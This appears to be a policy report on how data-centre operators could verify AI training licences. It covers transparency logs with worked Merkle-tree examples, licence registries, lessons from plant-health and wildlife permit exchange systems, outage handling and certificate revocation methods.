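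Permanently removing an authority would require published evidence from an independent panel, a chance for its government to reply, and a large majority in a vote from which the accused state is excluded. The permitted grounds should cover only how the authority issues and supervises licences, so that members could not use removal against each other in trade disputes. A fixed date for reassessment would give the government a reason to repair its system.

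Trager and colleagues want the governing board to include states with and without frontier AI industries, along with technical experts and civil society. They also suggest reserving seats for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for leading nuclear states. This might persuade powerful countries to join, but it would also give them more influence over decisions about their own regulators.

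## Public logs that expose improperly issued licences

Governments can remove an authority that sells licences only after somebody discovers the sales, and an operator is unlikely to discover them. A licence still passes every signature check if an official signed it for a bribe or on a minister's orders, or if an intruder got the regulator's system to sign it. The regulator's own records may not help either, because an intruder could tamper with them, as someone did at DigiNotar.

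A transparency log is a public record whose keeper can add entries but can't secretly change or remove them. If operators refused every licence missing from the log, a corrupt official would have to publish a false licence to make it usable, and other governments could read it.

### How eight licences become one number

Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries, two at a time, until only one hash is left. With the crude hash from the earlier examples, we can combine two numbers by adding the first to twice the second and taking the remainder after dividing by 33.

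| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Licences 1 to 8 | 8, 10, 26, 9, 30, 16, 3, 21 |
| Pairs | 28, 11, 29, 12 |
| Groups of four | 17, 20 |
| Root | 24 |

The first pair gives 8 + 2×10 = 28, and the others work the same way. The last number, 24, is the root hash. If anyone changes a licence, the root hash changes.

Licence 3 is the one with serial number 41 and a hash of 26. To prove that it is in the log, the keeper supplies three hashes: 9 for licence 4, 28 for the first pair and 20 for the last four licences. The operator hashes the licence itself and then calculates:

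1. 26 + 2×9 = 44, which leaves 11
2. 28 + 2×11 = 50, which leaves 17
3. 17 + 2×20 = 57, which leaves 24

The result matches the root, so the licence is in the log. If someone had raised the licence's cap from 2 to 3, its hash would be 29 and the same steps would end at 30.

With numbers this small, a cheat could work backwards to find three hashes that lead from a false licence to 24. SHA-256 makes this infeasible. Real logs also hash entries and pairs slightly differently, so that nobody can pass off a number from the middle of the tree as an entry. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies this difference.

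Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,000 licences needs a proof of ten hashes, or 320 bytes at 32 bytes each. Twenty regulators each issuing a dozen licences a year would take more than four years to issue that many.

### Checking that nobody has rewritten the log

The keeper regularly signs the root hash together with the number of entries and the time. The result is called a signed tree head, and anyone who saves one can use it later to detect whether the keeper has changed old entries.

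Suppose operator A saved the tree head when the log held only the first four licences and the root was 17. Once the log has eight, the keeper sends the operator one more hash, 20, and 17 + 2×20 again gives 24. This is called a consistency proof, and it shows that the first four licences are still there, unaltered and in the same order. With a real hash function, the keeper could not have produced such a proof if it had since deleted licence 2. Most consistency proofs need a few more hashes, but never more than 11 for a log of 1,000 entries.

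A dishonest keeper can still maintain two versions of the log. The keeper could show operator A a tree that contains a false licence and show foreign governments a tree that doesn't. Each version would pass every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that users have to trust the log unless they have some other way to compare what they see.

An independent witness stores the last tree head it signed and signs the next only after receiving a consistency proof between the two. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness can establish that a log only grows, but that several are needed to rule out a second version of the log.

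Suppose there are seven witnesses and operators require signatures from five. Two conflicting tree heads would need ten signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to cheat by signing both. If operators required only four signatures, one cheat would be enough. But requiring five would also let any three witnesses stop all new licences by refusing to sign, whereas blocking them would take four witnesses if only four signatures were required. Governments would therefore have to choose witnesses from countries that are unlikely to act together for either purpose. Today's witness network has a milder version of this problem, because its 15 dedicated devices are held by custodians around the world but, as transparency.dev notes, a single team is responsible for the whole network.

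### Certificate Transparency on the web

The web's Certificate Transparency is the largest system of this kind. Any trusted certificate authority can issue a certificate for any website, so Cloudflare (2025), a network company that runs logs itself, compares the list of authorities to "a castle with 150 doors". Google caught the false DigiNotar certificate because it had fixed in advance which keys were acceptable for its own sites, but that method doesn't scale to the whole web. In 2013 a Google team developed public logs instead. By April 2025 the logs had recorded more than 17 billion certificates.

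Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The authority puts the timestamps in the final certificate, and the browser looks for them.

Browser makers introduced the requirement gradually. Chrome has applied it since 2015 to certificates with extended identity checks and since 2018 to most others, according to Encryption Consulting. Firefox followed on desktop computers in version 135, according to *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025). Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and two different organisations must run the logs. Google has since made logging a duty for certificate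 authorities as well. DigiCert has logged all its public website certificates since 1 June 2026 and no longer lets customers opt out.

Chrome stops enforcing its rule if its list of approved logs is more than 70 days old. This keeps browsers that haven't been updated working, but it would be a poor model for training licences. An operator with an outdated list should put the booking on hold until it gets a current list.

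The timestamps are also weaker than the proofs described above. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) notes that the browser checks only that the log promised to publish a certificate, so a dishonest authority working with two dishonest logs could hide one. Google's engineers accepted this because websites need certificates within seconds and can't wait for the next tree. In the original design, browsers would compare tree heads with one another, but no browser seems to have done so. Chrome does check a small sample of connections against Google's own records, which could expose a hidden certificate after someone had used it. A licensing regulator could avoid this compromise, because a developer planning a 120-day run can wait a day for proof that the licence is in the log.

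### Certificates that the logs held and the owner missed

A recent case shows how much depends on the people who read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps millions of devices find websites. Cloudflare had not authorised any of them. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said it had issued them for internal testing and someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

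All 12 certificates were in public logs. Cloudflare runs logs and a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates, yet it missed the first one for more than 18 months. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Its staff also had not switched on alerts for every name, because they received more notices about other names than they could review by hand. On 1 September 2025 someone reported the certificates on a public forum. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two direct reports over the next two days, then acted on a third. By then Fina had revoked nine of the certificates of its own accord, and it revoked the other three the next day.

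The log let outsiders find the certificates and prove who had issued them, but discovery took 18 months, more than four times the length of the example run. It also depended partly on luck, because most of the software that uses this Cloudflare service doesn't require certificates to be in a log. Fina could have left them out, and that software would not have detected the omission.

### What the logs cost, and the newer designs

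Logs of web certificates have been expensive to run and fragile. Cloudflare describes databases of 5 to 10 terabytes that answer tens of millions of requests a day. Because an operator can't correct a published tree, a single bit flipped by faulty hardware has been enough to disqualify a log. In April 2025 only six organisations ran logs for the web. Compulsory logging can also make properly issued certificates unusable. According to agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), 16 authorities mishandled routine changes of log and issued certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected.

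A newer design stores the log as ordinary files, called tiles, which any web server can copy and serve. The log also adds a certificate to the tree before it returns a timestamp, which takes a second or two, so an honest keeper no longer has a backlog of certificates it has promised to add. McPherrin reports in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that a single server comfortably handled new entries for each of Let's Encrypt's three test logs, and cites an estimate of about $10,000 a year for running one log elsewhere. For training licences, with a few hundred entries a year, the computing would cost almost nothing, and most of the money would go on people to read the entries.

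Today an authority drafts a certificate and then sends it to logs that other organisations run. Under the May 2026 version of *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft standard (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the authority would first add an entry to its own log. Other parties, called cosigners, would then check that the authority has only added entries to the log and sign its new state. The certificate would consist of the entry, its inclusion proof and these signatures.

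The main motive for logging first is to save space. Signatures that resist quantum computers are much larger than today's. One standard method produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a compact current method. At the larger size, the certificate's signature and two log timestamps would together take 7,260 bytes on every website visit. A licence could easily carry that much, so the saving doesn't matter here, but logging first would still be useful.

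Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) claims that with the new certificates "it is impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree". That holds only if browsers require proof of inclusion and somebody publishes the entries. The IETF draft of the design allows cosigners to keep a full copy of the log but doesn't require it. The IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* page lists the 1 November 2026 revision as still a working draft. Google plans the first public certificates of this kind for early 2027, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, expects to have a production system that year.

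### A log for training licences

Each regulator could keep its own log, with witnesses in other countries. It would enter a licence, collect the witnesses' signatures and send the developer one file containing the licence, the inclusion proof and the signed tree head. The operator's offline check would then have three more steps:

1. Calculate the root from the licence and the hashes in the proof.
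2. Check the regulator's signature on that root, and count the valid witness signatures.
3. Refuse the licence if there are too few, or if the entry has not been public for long enough.

The last condition would give other governments time to object. If the example run could start on the day of the log entry and foreign officials took ten days to spot a problem, the developer would have used almost 9% of its cap by then. With a compulsory two-week wait, it would have used none. Regulators could issue licences slightly earlier so that the wait didn't shorten the 120 days.

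Some witnesses should have to keep and publish full copies of the log. A witness that sees only tree heads can't tell whether the regulator has released the licence that each hash represents, so a regulator could log a false licence properly and then withhold its text.

Logging would also address two problems described earlier. A regulator that had signed a tree head covering a licence would have to admit that the licence came from its own system, though it could still blame an intruder. Guinea's authorities, by contrast, could disown end-user certificates issued in their name. If witnesses dated their signatures, a regulator facing removal also could not backdate a licence to before the cut-off.

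An entry stays in the log after a regulator cancels the licence, so operators would still need a registry or another source to learn of cancellations.

### Who could recognise a wrong entry

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to a shop's security cameras when nobody is watching the screens. The recording may help after a theft but won't stop one. It adds that "lies can also be recorded in logs", and that whoever designs a log should work out who is able to spot them. For a website certificate, only the website's owner can be sure. For a log of software packages used by the Go programming language, anyone can check that the same version never appears with two different hashes.

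Improperly issued training licences are harder to catch with a public log than false website certificates. A website's owner is the victim of a false certificate and so has a reason to look for it. A developer that bribed an official for a licence already knows it is improper and wants nobody else to notice, so the checking would fall to people with less information.

| Wrong entry | Who could recognise it |
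|---|---|
| A licence in the name of a developer that never applied | That developer |
| Two licences for the same run, or with the same serial number | Anyone who reads the whole log |
| A cap or a holder outside the regulator's agreed powers | Other regulators |
| A licence that an intruder obtained from the issuing system | The regulator's own staff, by comparing the log with their decisions |
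| A licence granted for a bribe, with the paperwork in order | Perhaps an honest colleague or an outside auditor, but not from the entry alone |

The regulator could make the last kind easier to find by logging a hash of the risk assessment and the names of the offices that approved it. An auditor could later demand the assessment and use the hash to confirm that nobody had written it after the log entry. A bribed official could still write a convincing assessment in advance.

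With only 240 licences a year, one person could read every log entry from 20 regulators, which Cloudflare could never have done with its certificates. Readers should download the whole log instead of searching it because, according to transparency.dev, a log cannot prove that a search has returned every match.

Developers and governments would object to publishing everything, though. Competitors could learn from a full entry when a company planned to train its next model and at what scale, and a hostile state could learn which buildings held the chips. The regulator could publish only a hash of each licence, made with a secret random number so that nobody could guess the contents. Outsiders could then count the licences but not judge whether any had been improperly issued. It might be better to publish the issuer, the holder, the date and an approximate cap, and to show the sites and the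 training plan only to other regulators. Those regulators could check the details against what they knew of the developer, although some governments would no doubt also use them for intelligence.

Governments might also want to leave military training runs out of the log. If they ordered domestic data centres to accept unlogged licences, foreign readers would have no entry to question.

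## Registries of licences and the direct exchange of permits between authorities

In the arms trade, a phone call to the issuing government could have exposed many fraudulent end-user certificates, including authentic ones that corrupt officials had sold. A registry would let an operator's computer make the same check on a training licence by querying the issuing authority's database of licences and their current status. Governments could also have the issuing authority send the licence directly, instead of relying on a file that the developer carries. Plant-health authorities already exchange about 300,000 certificates a month this way, but wildlife authorities have no comparable system.

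### What a registry adds to a signature

A false licence signed with a stolen key passes the signature check, but an operator that looked it up in the regulator's registry would find no record of it. A registry can also show that the regulator has cancelled a licence since signing it.

A registry would help much less against a bribed official or an intruder in the issuing system, because either would probably create a registry entry along with the licence. Most of the forged COVID certificates apparently came from these two sources.

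An operator should send the registry a hash of the whole licence file as well as the serial number. A thief with the regulator's key could give a false licence the serial number of a real one, and a registry that compared only serial numbers would confirm it. With the hash, the registry can also check the file against the regulator's own copy, and the false licence's hash would not match.

Consecutive serial numbers would also reveal how many licences a regulator had issued, since anyone allowed to query the registry could try 1, 2, 3 and so on until there was no match. Requiring the hash prevents this too, because nobody can guess the hash of a licence they have never seen.

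### Who should be able to look up a licence

A regulator could publish its whole registry, open it only to approved operators and other authorities, or answer only yes or no when someone asks whether a particular licence is valid.

| | Fully public | Approved operators and authorities only | Yes or no about one licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Anyone can look for duplicates, unlikely holders and developers that never applied | Fewer people can look, but they know more about the industry | An operator can check the licence in front of it, but nobody can search for other suspicious ones |
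| Trade secrets | Exposed, unless the regulator leaves out most of the licence | Exposed to everyone with full access | Almost none exposed |
| What rivals learn about training plans | The size, dates and sites of each run | The same, if a rival is also an approved operator | Only that a licence they already have a copy of is valid |
| What spies need | An internet connection | One stolen account or one willing insider | A way into the database itself |

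A fully public registry would expose improper licences best, for the same reasons as a public log. But it would also reveal the same training plans as a full log entry, and a competitor could time its own release to come first.

Even if only approved operators have access to the registry, each should see only the licences that name its own sites. Several large cloud providers also train their own AI models, and if they could read every licence, they could study the plans of their customers and their customers' competitors.

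Even if a registry returns only yes or no, spies who break into it may find a complete database of sites and dates. The regulator could keep the full licences on a computer with no internet connection and put only their hashes and current status online. For 240 licences a year, the hashes would take up 7,680 bytes, and an intruder would learn almost nothing from them.

The yes-or-no design seems best for operators, who already have the licence and need only confirmation. It would be a poor way to supervise regulators, because nobody could browse it, so governments would also need a public log.

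### How American law treats export licence files

The United States keeps similar records, those of export licences, largely secret. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications and decisions from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing them is in the national interest. A journalist or a foreign company therefore can't normally look up who has permission to sell advanced chips to whom. The Arms Export Control Act is slightly more open, requiring the government to disclose the destination countries and the types and quantities of arms it has licensed unless the President decides that this would harm the national interest.

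This secrecy protects companies' plans, but it also stops outsiders from noticing a licence that officials should have refused. If the United States based AI training licences on export-control law, which it has already applied to two Anthropic models, a public registry would probably need new legislation or a national-interest decision for each release of information. Even confirming to a foreign data centre that a licence is valid might raise legal questions, so Congress would do better to authorise such replies explicitly.

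### How the ePhyto Hub works

Many countries admit plants and plant products only with a phytosanitary certificate, in which the exporting country's plant-health authority states that the goods meet the importing country's rules on pests and diseases. These authorities send each other electronic certificates through the ePhyto Hub. The secretariat of the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty, manages the hub, and UNICC, a UN computing centre, runs the equipment.

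Fact sheets by IPPC (2016) and IPPC (2019) describe the route a certificate takes:

1. The exporting authority creates the certificate in its own computer system. A country without one can use a ready-made web system, the GeNS.
2. The authority's system connects to the Hub and proves its identity with a digital certificate, much as a secure website does.
3. The Hub reads the electronic envelope, which names the destination, but not the phytosanitary certificate inside.
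4. The Hub stores the message until the importing authority collects it. Each authority can collect only the messages addressed to it.
5. After delivery, the Hub deletes the message and keeps only a record of the transaction.

An importing authority that receives a certificate through the Hub doesn't need to examine a trader's copy for signs of forgery. A forger would have to get into the exporting authority's system or steal its credentials. A corrupt inspector could still send a false certificate, and the Hub would deliver it like any other.

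The Hub is therefore a delivery service, not a registry. Nobody can use it a year later to check whether a certificate was genuine, because it will no longer have a copy. This also makes it a much less attractive target for spies than a permanent database.

IPPC (2026) reported in March that 100 countries were exchanging certificates, and that the monthly average had risen from 250,000 to 300,000. In June, IPPC's *Strengthening global digital phytosanitary certification* (2026) gave a May figure of "over 250 000" a month, which is probably a looser description rather than evidence of a fall. The June publication also put the number of registered countries at 151, so about a third had registered but were not yet exchanging certificates regularly.

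According to IPPC's *ePhyto Steering Group Meeting* (2026), some countries' authorities lack computers, and some find it very hard to set up digital signatures because of the certification authority's requirements. In the Philippines, use of the ePhyto system had fallen, perhaps because of technical faults or because staff did not know how to use parts of it. The steering group also discussed alerting countries when a certificate has gone uncollected for a day. Without an alert, the sender may assume that the importing authority has the certificate when nobody there has downloaded it.

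### Could a similar hub deliver training licences?

The Hub connects public authorities, but a private company would check a training licence. IPPC's members have decided against sending certificates to outsiders. IPPC's *Report of the CPM bureau meeting, 4-6 and 13 March 2026* (2026) describes a proposal from an investment centre at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to forward copies to third parties, which would help traders get bank loans. The bureau replied that members had already ruled this out in 2025, because a phytosanitary certificate is solely a communication between national authorities. According to IPPC's *CPM-20 Report* (2026), the full membership then agreed that only those authorities should give certificate information to third parties.

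An AI hub could follow this rule by sending each licence to the regulator in the country where the chips are, and that regulator would pass it on to the operator. The regulator would then learn of the run before it started and could object. But a slow regulator could use up the four days the example run has to spare. Sending licences straight to operators would be faster, and seems reasonable when the law makes them responsible for the check. Governments would have to agree to this at the outset, since the IPPC's experience suggests that authorities don't readily admit private companies later.

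A hub for training licences would also reveal more through its traffic than the hub for plant certificates does. The plant hub carries 300,000 certificates a month, so one more message from Kenya to the Netherlands reveals very little. Twenty regulators that each issued a dozen licences a year would together send about 20 a month. Anyone who could see the sender and recipient of a single message might infer that a large training run would soon begin in a particular country. Regulators could hide which messages contain licences by sending every participant an encrypted message each day, most of them empty.

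### Why wildlife permits have no equivalent

CITES, the endangered species treaty, requires permits for cross-border trade in the animals and plants it lists. Its members have worked on electronic permits for many years, and Costa Rica has had a national system since 2008. But in December 2020 only a few systems for exchanging permits were running, and each linked one country directly to another, according to CITES's *Global workshop on modern customs procedures for improved control of trade* (2020).

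CITES's *Authentication and control of permits* (2022) summarises a study of 17 countries, no two of which handled permits in exactly the same way. Ten had automated application systems. Five were taking part in pilots for exchanging permit data, and three of those were exchanging it automatically. None could electronically track how a permit had been used across borders. Most of the countries belonged to the CITES working group on electronic systems, so they were probably more advanced than average.

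Customs officers in the exporting country are supposed to stamp a permit and record the quantity leaving, which also shows that the trader can't use the permit for another export. When a permit arrives without this endorsement and officials have no registry to consult, most of the 17 countries in the study hold the shipment and ask the issuing authority whether the permit is valid. A few accept the permit anyway, and a few refuse it.

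Progress since then has been slow. According to CITES's *Electronic systems and information technology* (February 2025), 33 of the 163 countries that responded to a 2023 UN survey had partly introduced electronic CITES permits, and another 14 were planning to. None reported a complete system, which by the survey's definition must exchange permit data with other countries.

In December 2025 the treaty's members adopted a decision with the same title, CITES's *Electronic systems and information technology* (2025). It invites countries to keep reliable back-up systems, to consider pilot projects that replace the customs stamp with a QR code, and to tell the secretariat which security features and standards their codes use. These steps are sensible but voluntary, and none commits a country to joining a shared hub.

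IPPC had 185 members in March 2026 and CITES has 184 national permit authorities, so the size of the treaties doesn't explain the difference. It probably has several other causes.

Most importantly, plant-health authorities agreed on one central exchange so that they don't have to connect in pairs, much as ICAO's directory does for passport keys. The IPPC still took a long time to put this into practice. According to *ePhyto A brief history* (IPPC, 2020), early discussions covered whether to exchange certificates bilaterally or through a central pool, and a working group met in South Korea in June 2011 to identify what countries needed to standardise.

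Joining the Hub is also fairly easy. A country with few resources can use the GeNS through a web browser, and the GeNS prints paper certificates for destinations outside the Hub, according to *ePhyto for beginners* (2020). A country with its own software can use shared code samples. Since July 2018, an automatic tool has reported faults that previously made messages unreadable to the receiving country, according to UNICC's *IPPC ePhyto Solution, Four Years In*. CITES has a ready-made system too, but by February 2025 the UN agency that maintains it had installed it only in Mozambique and Sri Lanka.

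Wildlife permits are harder to send electronically because customs officers add an endorsement and the quantity exported after the permit authority has issued them. A message sent on the day of issue would lack both. Fourteen of the 17 countries in the 2022 study had other enforcement bodies working alongside customs, but only five had a formal group to coordinate them. Electronic exchange may not be worth the cost for countries that issue few permits.

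As with a wildlife permit, a hub could deliver a training licence once but couldn't show how much of the compute cap remained.

Although the Hub has grown, contributions in 2025 reached just half of the target, which covered only maintenance. The IPPC thanked 22 countries and the European Union for contributing, far fewer than use the Hub. A licensing registry on which billion-dollar training runs depended would need more reliable funding, perhaps from licence fees.

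### QR codes and false registries

Many electronic permits have a QR code that an officer can scan to open the issuing authority's record online. But a forger could make a false permit whose code opens an imitation of the official website with a matching record.

CITES has given conflicting advice about this danger. Its 2022 summary stated that two-dimensional barcodes, which include QR codes, "cannot be forged". Its 2025 guidelines describe a false permit with a code leading to a false website as relatively easy to make. The later advice is right, since anyone can generate a QR code. The guidelines add that requiring a password on the website could be counterproductive, because it makes the site look more trustworthy.

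The CITES guidelines compare five designs for permit codes. They rate security as low for a code that links directly to a copy of the permit, and low to medium for a link to a website that controls access. They also give a low rating to a code containing plain permit data without a link, because a forger can encode false data just as easily. They rate the two designs with digital signatures as high. CITES prefers a code containing the permit data and the issuer's signature, which an officer can check offline. However, border agencies then need public keys from all 184 authorities, some of which have several issuing offices. The guidelines suggest managing the keys through five regional hubs or one global hub.

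Hong Kong's new permits are closer to the website design. Since 1 February 2026 each has carried a QR code that opens a government page showing a green tick and the permit's details, according to a notice that CITES (2026) published at China's request. Officers should compare these details with the paper copy and check that the web address ends in "gov.hk". They can instead go directly to the official address and enter the permit number and a security code. This is safer because the address comes from the notice instead of from the permit, so a busy officer doesn't have to check it carefully on a small screen.

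The evidence that QR codes reduce fraud is thin. Sri Lanka's permit authority reported at the December 2020 workshop that no fraudulent permits had appeared since its electronic system began that February, and credited the codes. But the report covers only ten months, most of them during the pandemic, and the authority was judging its own system. A foreign officer who accepted a false Sri Lankan permit without scanning it would not have known to report it. The codes may well have helped, but we can't tell how much from this record.

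An operator can avoid false registries by taking both the registry's address and the regulator's public key from its trust list. The status address in the example licence would then serve only as a cross-check. If the two addresses differed, the operator would have reason to stop and call the regulator on a telephone number also taken from the trust list.

The registry should sign its replies as well, in case someone intercepts the connection. Each reply also needs to include a fresh number chosen by the operator, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The small RSA key from the earlier examples can show how this works. Suppose operator A asks about serial number 41 and sends the number 58. The reply contains the serial number, a 1 for "valid" and the operator's number, which gives the digits 4, 1, 1, 5 and 8. Their crude hash is:

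4×1 + 1×2 + 1×3 + 5×4 + 8×5 = 69, which leaves 3 after division by 33

The registry raises 3 to the power of 7 to get 2,187, then divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 9. This is the signature. The operator cubes 9 to get 729 and divides by 33. The remainder is 3, which matches the hash, so the reply is genuine. The next day the operator sends 72 instead, which makes the hash 14. If someone supplies yesterday's signature, the result is still 3, so the operator rejects the reply. A real registry would use a separate key for replies, because the licence-signing key should stay offline.

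### What to do when the registry is down

In early January 2026 a security certificate for connections to the ePhyto system expired. Technicians should have renewed it, but their organisation had scheduled a "change freeze", a period when staff may not make significant changes to computer systems. Some GeNS users could not log in for about 33 hours, according to the IPPC's *Examen de incidentes recientes de ePhyto* (2026). An incomplete repair then caused further trouble for some countries that connect through the Hub, and a few had problems for several weeks because their own systems also needed changes.

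Anyone could have known the expiry date in advance, and no attacker was involved. The same kind of mistake took down the Australian Senate's web services for six hours. According to iTnews' *Errant security certificate behind six-hour Senate web service outage* (2026), the parliament's IT department normally bought its certificates from one provider, but this one came from another and nobody had documented it. A licensing registry should keep a complete list of its certificates, renew them well before they expire, and let operators test the replacements first. IPPC now requires two weeks' notice of technical work and allows urgent exceptions to a change freeze.

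Such failures become more serious as electronic documents replace paper. Ukraine has used electronic certificates for plant exports to the EU since November 2025, and issues paper ones only if the importing country requires them, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Ukraine to switch to electronic phytosanitary certificates for exports to the EU*. CITES sensibly concluded from its own study of barcodes that officers need reliable information both online and offline.

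An operator needs a rule for registry outages before one happens. If a developer asks to start a run while the registry is down, the operator should hold the booking and try to reach the regulator another way. The example run has about 102 hours to spare, so a 33-hour delay would use roughly a third of that, which would be unwelcome but tolerable. Starting without the check would be riskier, because a forger could wait for an outage, or cause one, before presenting a false licence.

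A run that has already passed its checks should be allowed to continue when the registry can't be checked. The example run uses 1.2% of its compute cap in 33 hours, so letting it continue for that long would add little risk even if the regulator had just cancelled the licence. Stopping 50,000 chips at once because another organisation's certificate had expired would be wasteful, and it would let a hostile government halt foreign training runs by attacking a website.

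If the registry is down, the operator could therefore allow a grace period of 72 hours, during which the run would use 2.6% of its cap, and then pause the run. The 72-hour limit should apply to all outages combined over the whole licence, because otherwise a developer with a cancelled licence could benefit from a series of short outages. The operator should also confirm the outage from a second internet connection rather than accept the customer's word.

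Neither rule would keep a run going through an outage lasting weeks, so regulators also need a back-up that doesn't depend on the registry's website. Each regulator could sign a daily list of the hashes of its valid licences and send copies to several others. The list would be only a few kilobytes, small enough to email. The operator could safely accept it from any of these regulators because it can check the signature. The grace period would then matter only if all the copies were unavailable at once.

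## Finding out whether a licence has been revoked

Operators could learn that a licence has been revoked by querying a registry or checking a signed list published daily. Web browsers have used versions of both methods for decades to check for revoked certificates, with poor results for most of that time. Many of their difficulties came from the size of the web and would hardly affect a system with a few hundred training licences. But browsers also had to decide what to do when no answer came, and that decision would be harder for operators, because wrongly refusing a licence could halt a training run.

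### Revocation lists

A certificate authority's revocation list is a signed file that contains the serial number of every unexpired certificate the authority has cancelled, when it was cancelled and sometimes why. The list has an expiry date, after which a browser needs a new one.

Revocation lists grew with the web. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 of them every day for six months. Half were smaller than 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. The median certificate's list was 51 KB, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB. In 2014 a software bug called Heartbleed may have exposed many websites' secret keys. The share of unexpired certificates that authorities had revoked then rose from just over 1% to more than 8%, so the lists were longest when people most needed them.

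Each entry took 38 bytes on average, so a list of 240 revoked training licences would be only about 9 KB.

### Asking about one certificate at a time

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which dates from 1999, lets a browser check with the issuer whether a single certificate has been revoked. The issuer returns a signed answer, usually under 1 KB.

The browser has to wait for the issuer's answer, though. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Chrome developer, gave a median wait of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. Issuers later sped this up by keeping copies of their answers on servers around the world, but Mozilla's *CRLite* still reports a median delay of 100 milliseconds. The issuer also learns from each query which website someone at a particular internet address is about to visit. Most queries are unencrypted,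 so others on the network can read them too.

The services were not very reliable either. For *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018), Chung, Lok and colleagues queried 536 of them every hour from six locations around the world for more than four months, and found that 36.8% had at least one outage, typically lasting a few hours. During a two-hour failure at one issuer, Comodo, three of the six locations could not get status answers for about 163,000 popular websites. The paper gives an overall failure rate of 1.7%, which is probably too low, because its averages for individual locations run from 2.2% to 5.7%.

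Five services also wrongly reported at least one certificate as "good" when the same issuer's revocation list showed that it had been cancelled. Two of the issuers explained that they kept separate databases for lists and queries. A licensing regulator should use the same database to publish its list and answer queries.

### When no answer comes

Browser makers had to choose whether to reject a certificate ("hard-fail") or accept it ("soft-fail") when the browser can't get an answer about its status.

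Nearly all browsers chose soft-fail, and ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) explains why. Connections fail for many innocent reasons. Hotel wifi, for example, often blocks everything except its login page, and the browser may need to check that page's certificate before the guest can log in. If every browser used hard-fail, an attacker could also take down many websites by overwhelming one status service.

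An attacker who can use a revoked certificate against someone can usually block that person's status queries as well. ImperialViolet's 2012 post therefore compares soft-fail, which accepts a certificate when the query gets no answer, to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The attacker may not need to block the query, since a signed answer from before the revocation remains usable until it expires. OCSP has an optional protection against this reuse, but Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, says few services support it.

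Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system with up to 244 differently configured certificates. Every desktop browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when no revocation information was available. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Chrome had already stopped making most of these checks in 2012.

### Stapled answers

With "stapling", the website collects a signed status answer in advance and sends it with its certificate, so the visitor doesn't have to wait for a separate query and the issuer doesn't learn who is visiting.

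Few websites used stapling at first. In March 2015, Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates were hosted only on servers that supported stapling, although their method missed some. Three years later, Chung and colleagues found stapling on roughly 35% of popular websites whose certificates supported OCSP. The figures are not directly comparable, since popular sites were more likely to use stapling, but its use was clearly growing.

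Stapling alone didn't solve the soft-fail problem, because an attacker with a revoked certificate could leave out the answer. A later extension, Must-Staple, marked a certificate as unacceptable without a stapled answer. In 2018 only 0.02% of valid certificates had it, and Firefox was the only major browser that enforced it, though not on iPhones. The Apache web server sometimes sent expired answers, and threw away good ones when it failed to get a replacement. The security researcher Scott Helme adds that website owners did not want their sites to depend on a status service they didn't control.

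### The end of OCSP and the return of lists

In 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. Its *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) requires an issuer to publish a new list within 24 hours of revoking a certificate.

Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas gives privacy as the main reason, because a government could have compelled Let's Encrypt to record who was visiting which sites. The service was also a burden to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak that year, or more than 140,000 a second.

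The change left a gap on Linux, which has no standard way for programs to share revocation lists (Alden, 2025, *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure*). Much data-centre software runs on Linux, so a licensing scheme should give operators a tested program for fetching its lists.

Browser makers now process the revocation lists centrally and send the results to their users. Chrome sends only selected revocations. Liu and colleagues found that it covered 0.35% of all revocations in 2015, and Mozilla put its coverage at about 1% in 2025. Mozilla's own system, CRLite, aims to cover every revocation. It uses a filter, a compact table that flags every revoked certificate but also flags some valid ones by mistake. Because public logs show which certificates exist, Mozilla can find these mistakes in advance and add a second filter to correct them. If the first filter wrongly flagged 1% of 900 million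 valid certificates, the second would only have to distinguish those 9 million from the revoked ones.

*Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) reports that in November 2024 this method fitted the status of more than 900 million valid and 8 million revoked certificates into 6.7 MB, less than one byte per revoked certificate. Firefox downloads about 300 KB per user a day on average, updates every 12 hours, and checks certificates without contacting anyone. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users with Firefox 137.

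CRLite still depends on complete logs. In April 2026, replying to Valsorda's post in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026), Schanck wrote that Mozilla was struggling to keep up with several logs and that certificates recorded only in those logs entered CRLite "slowly, if at all".

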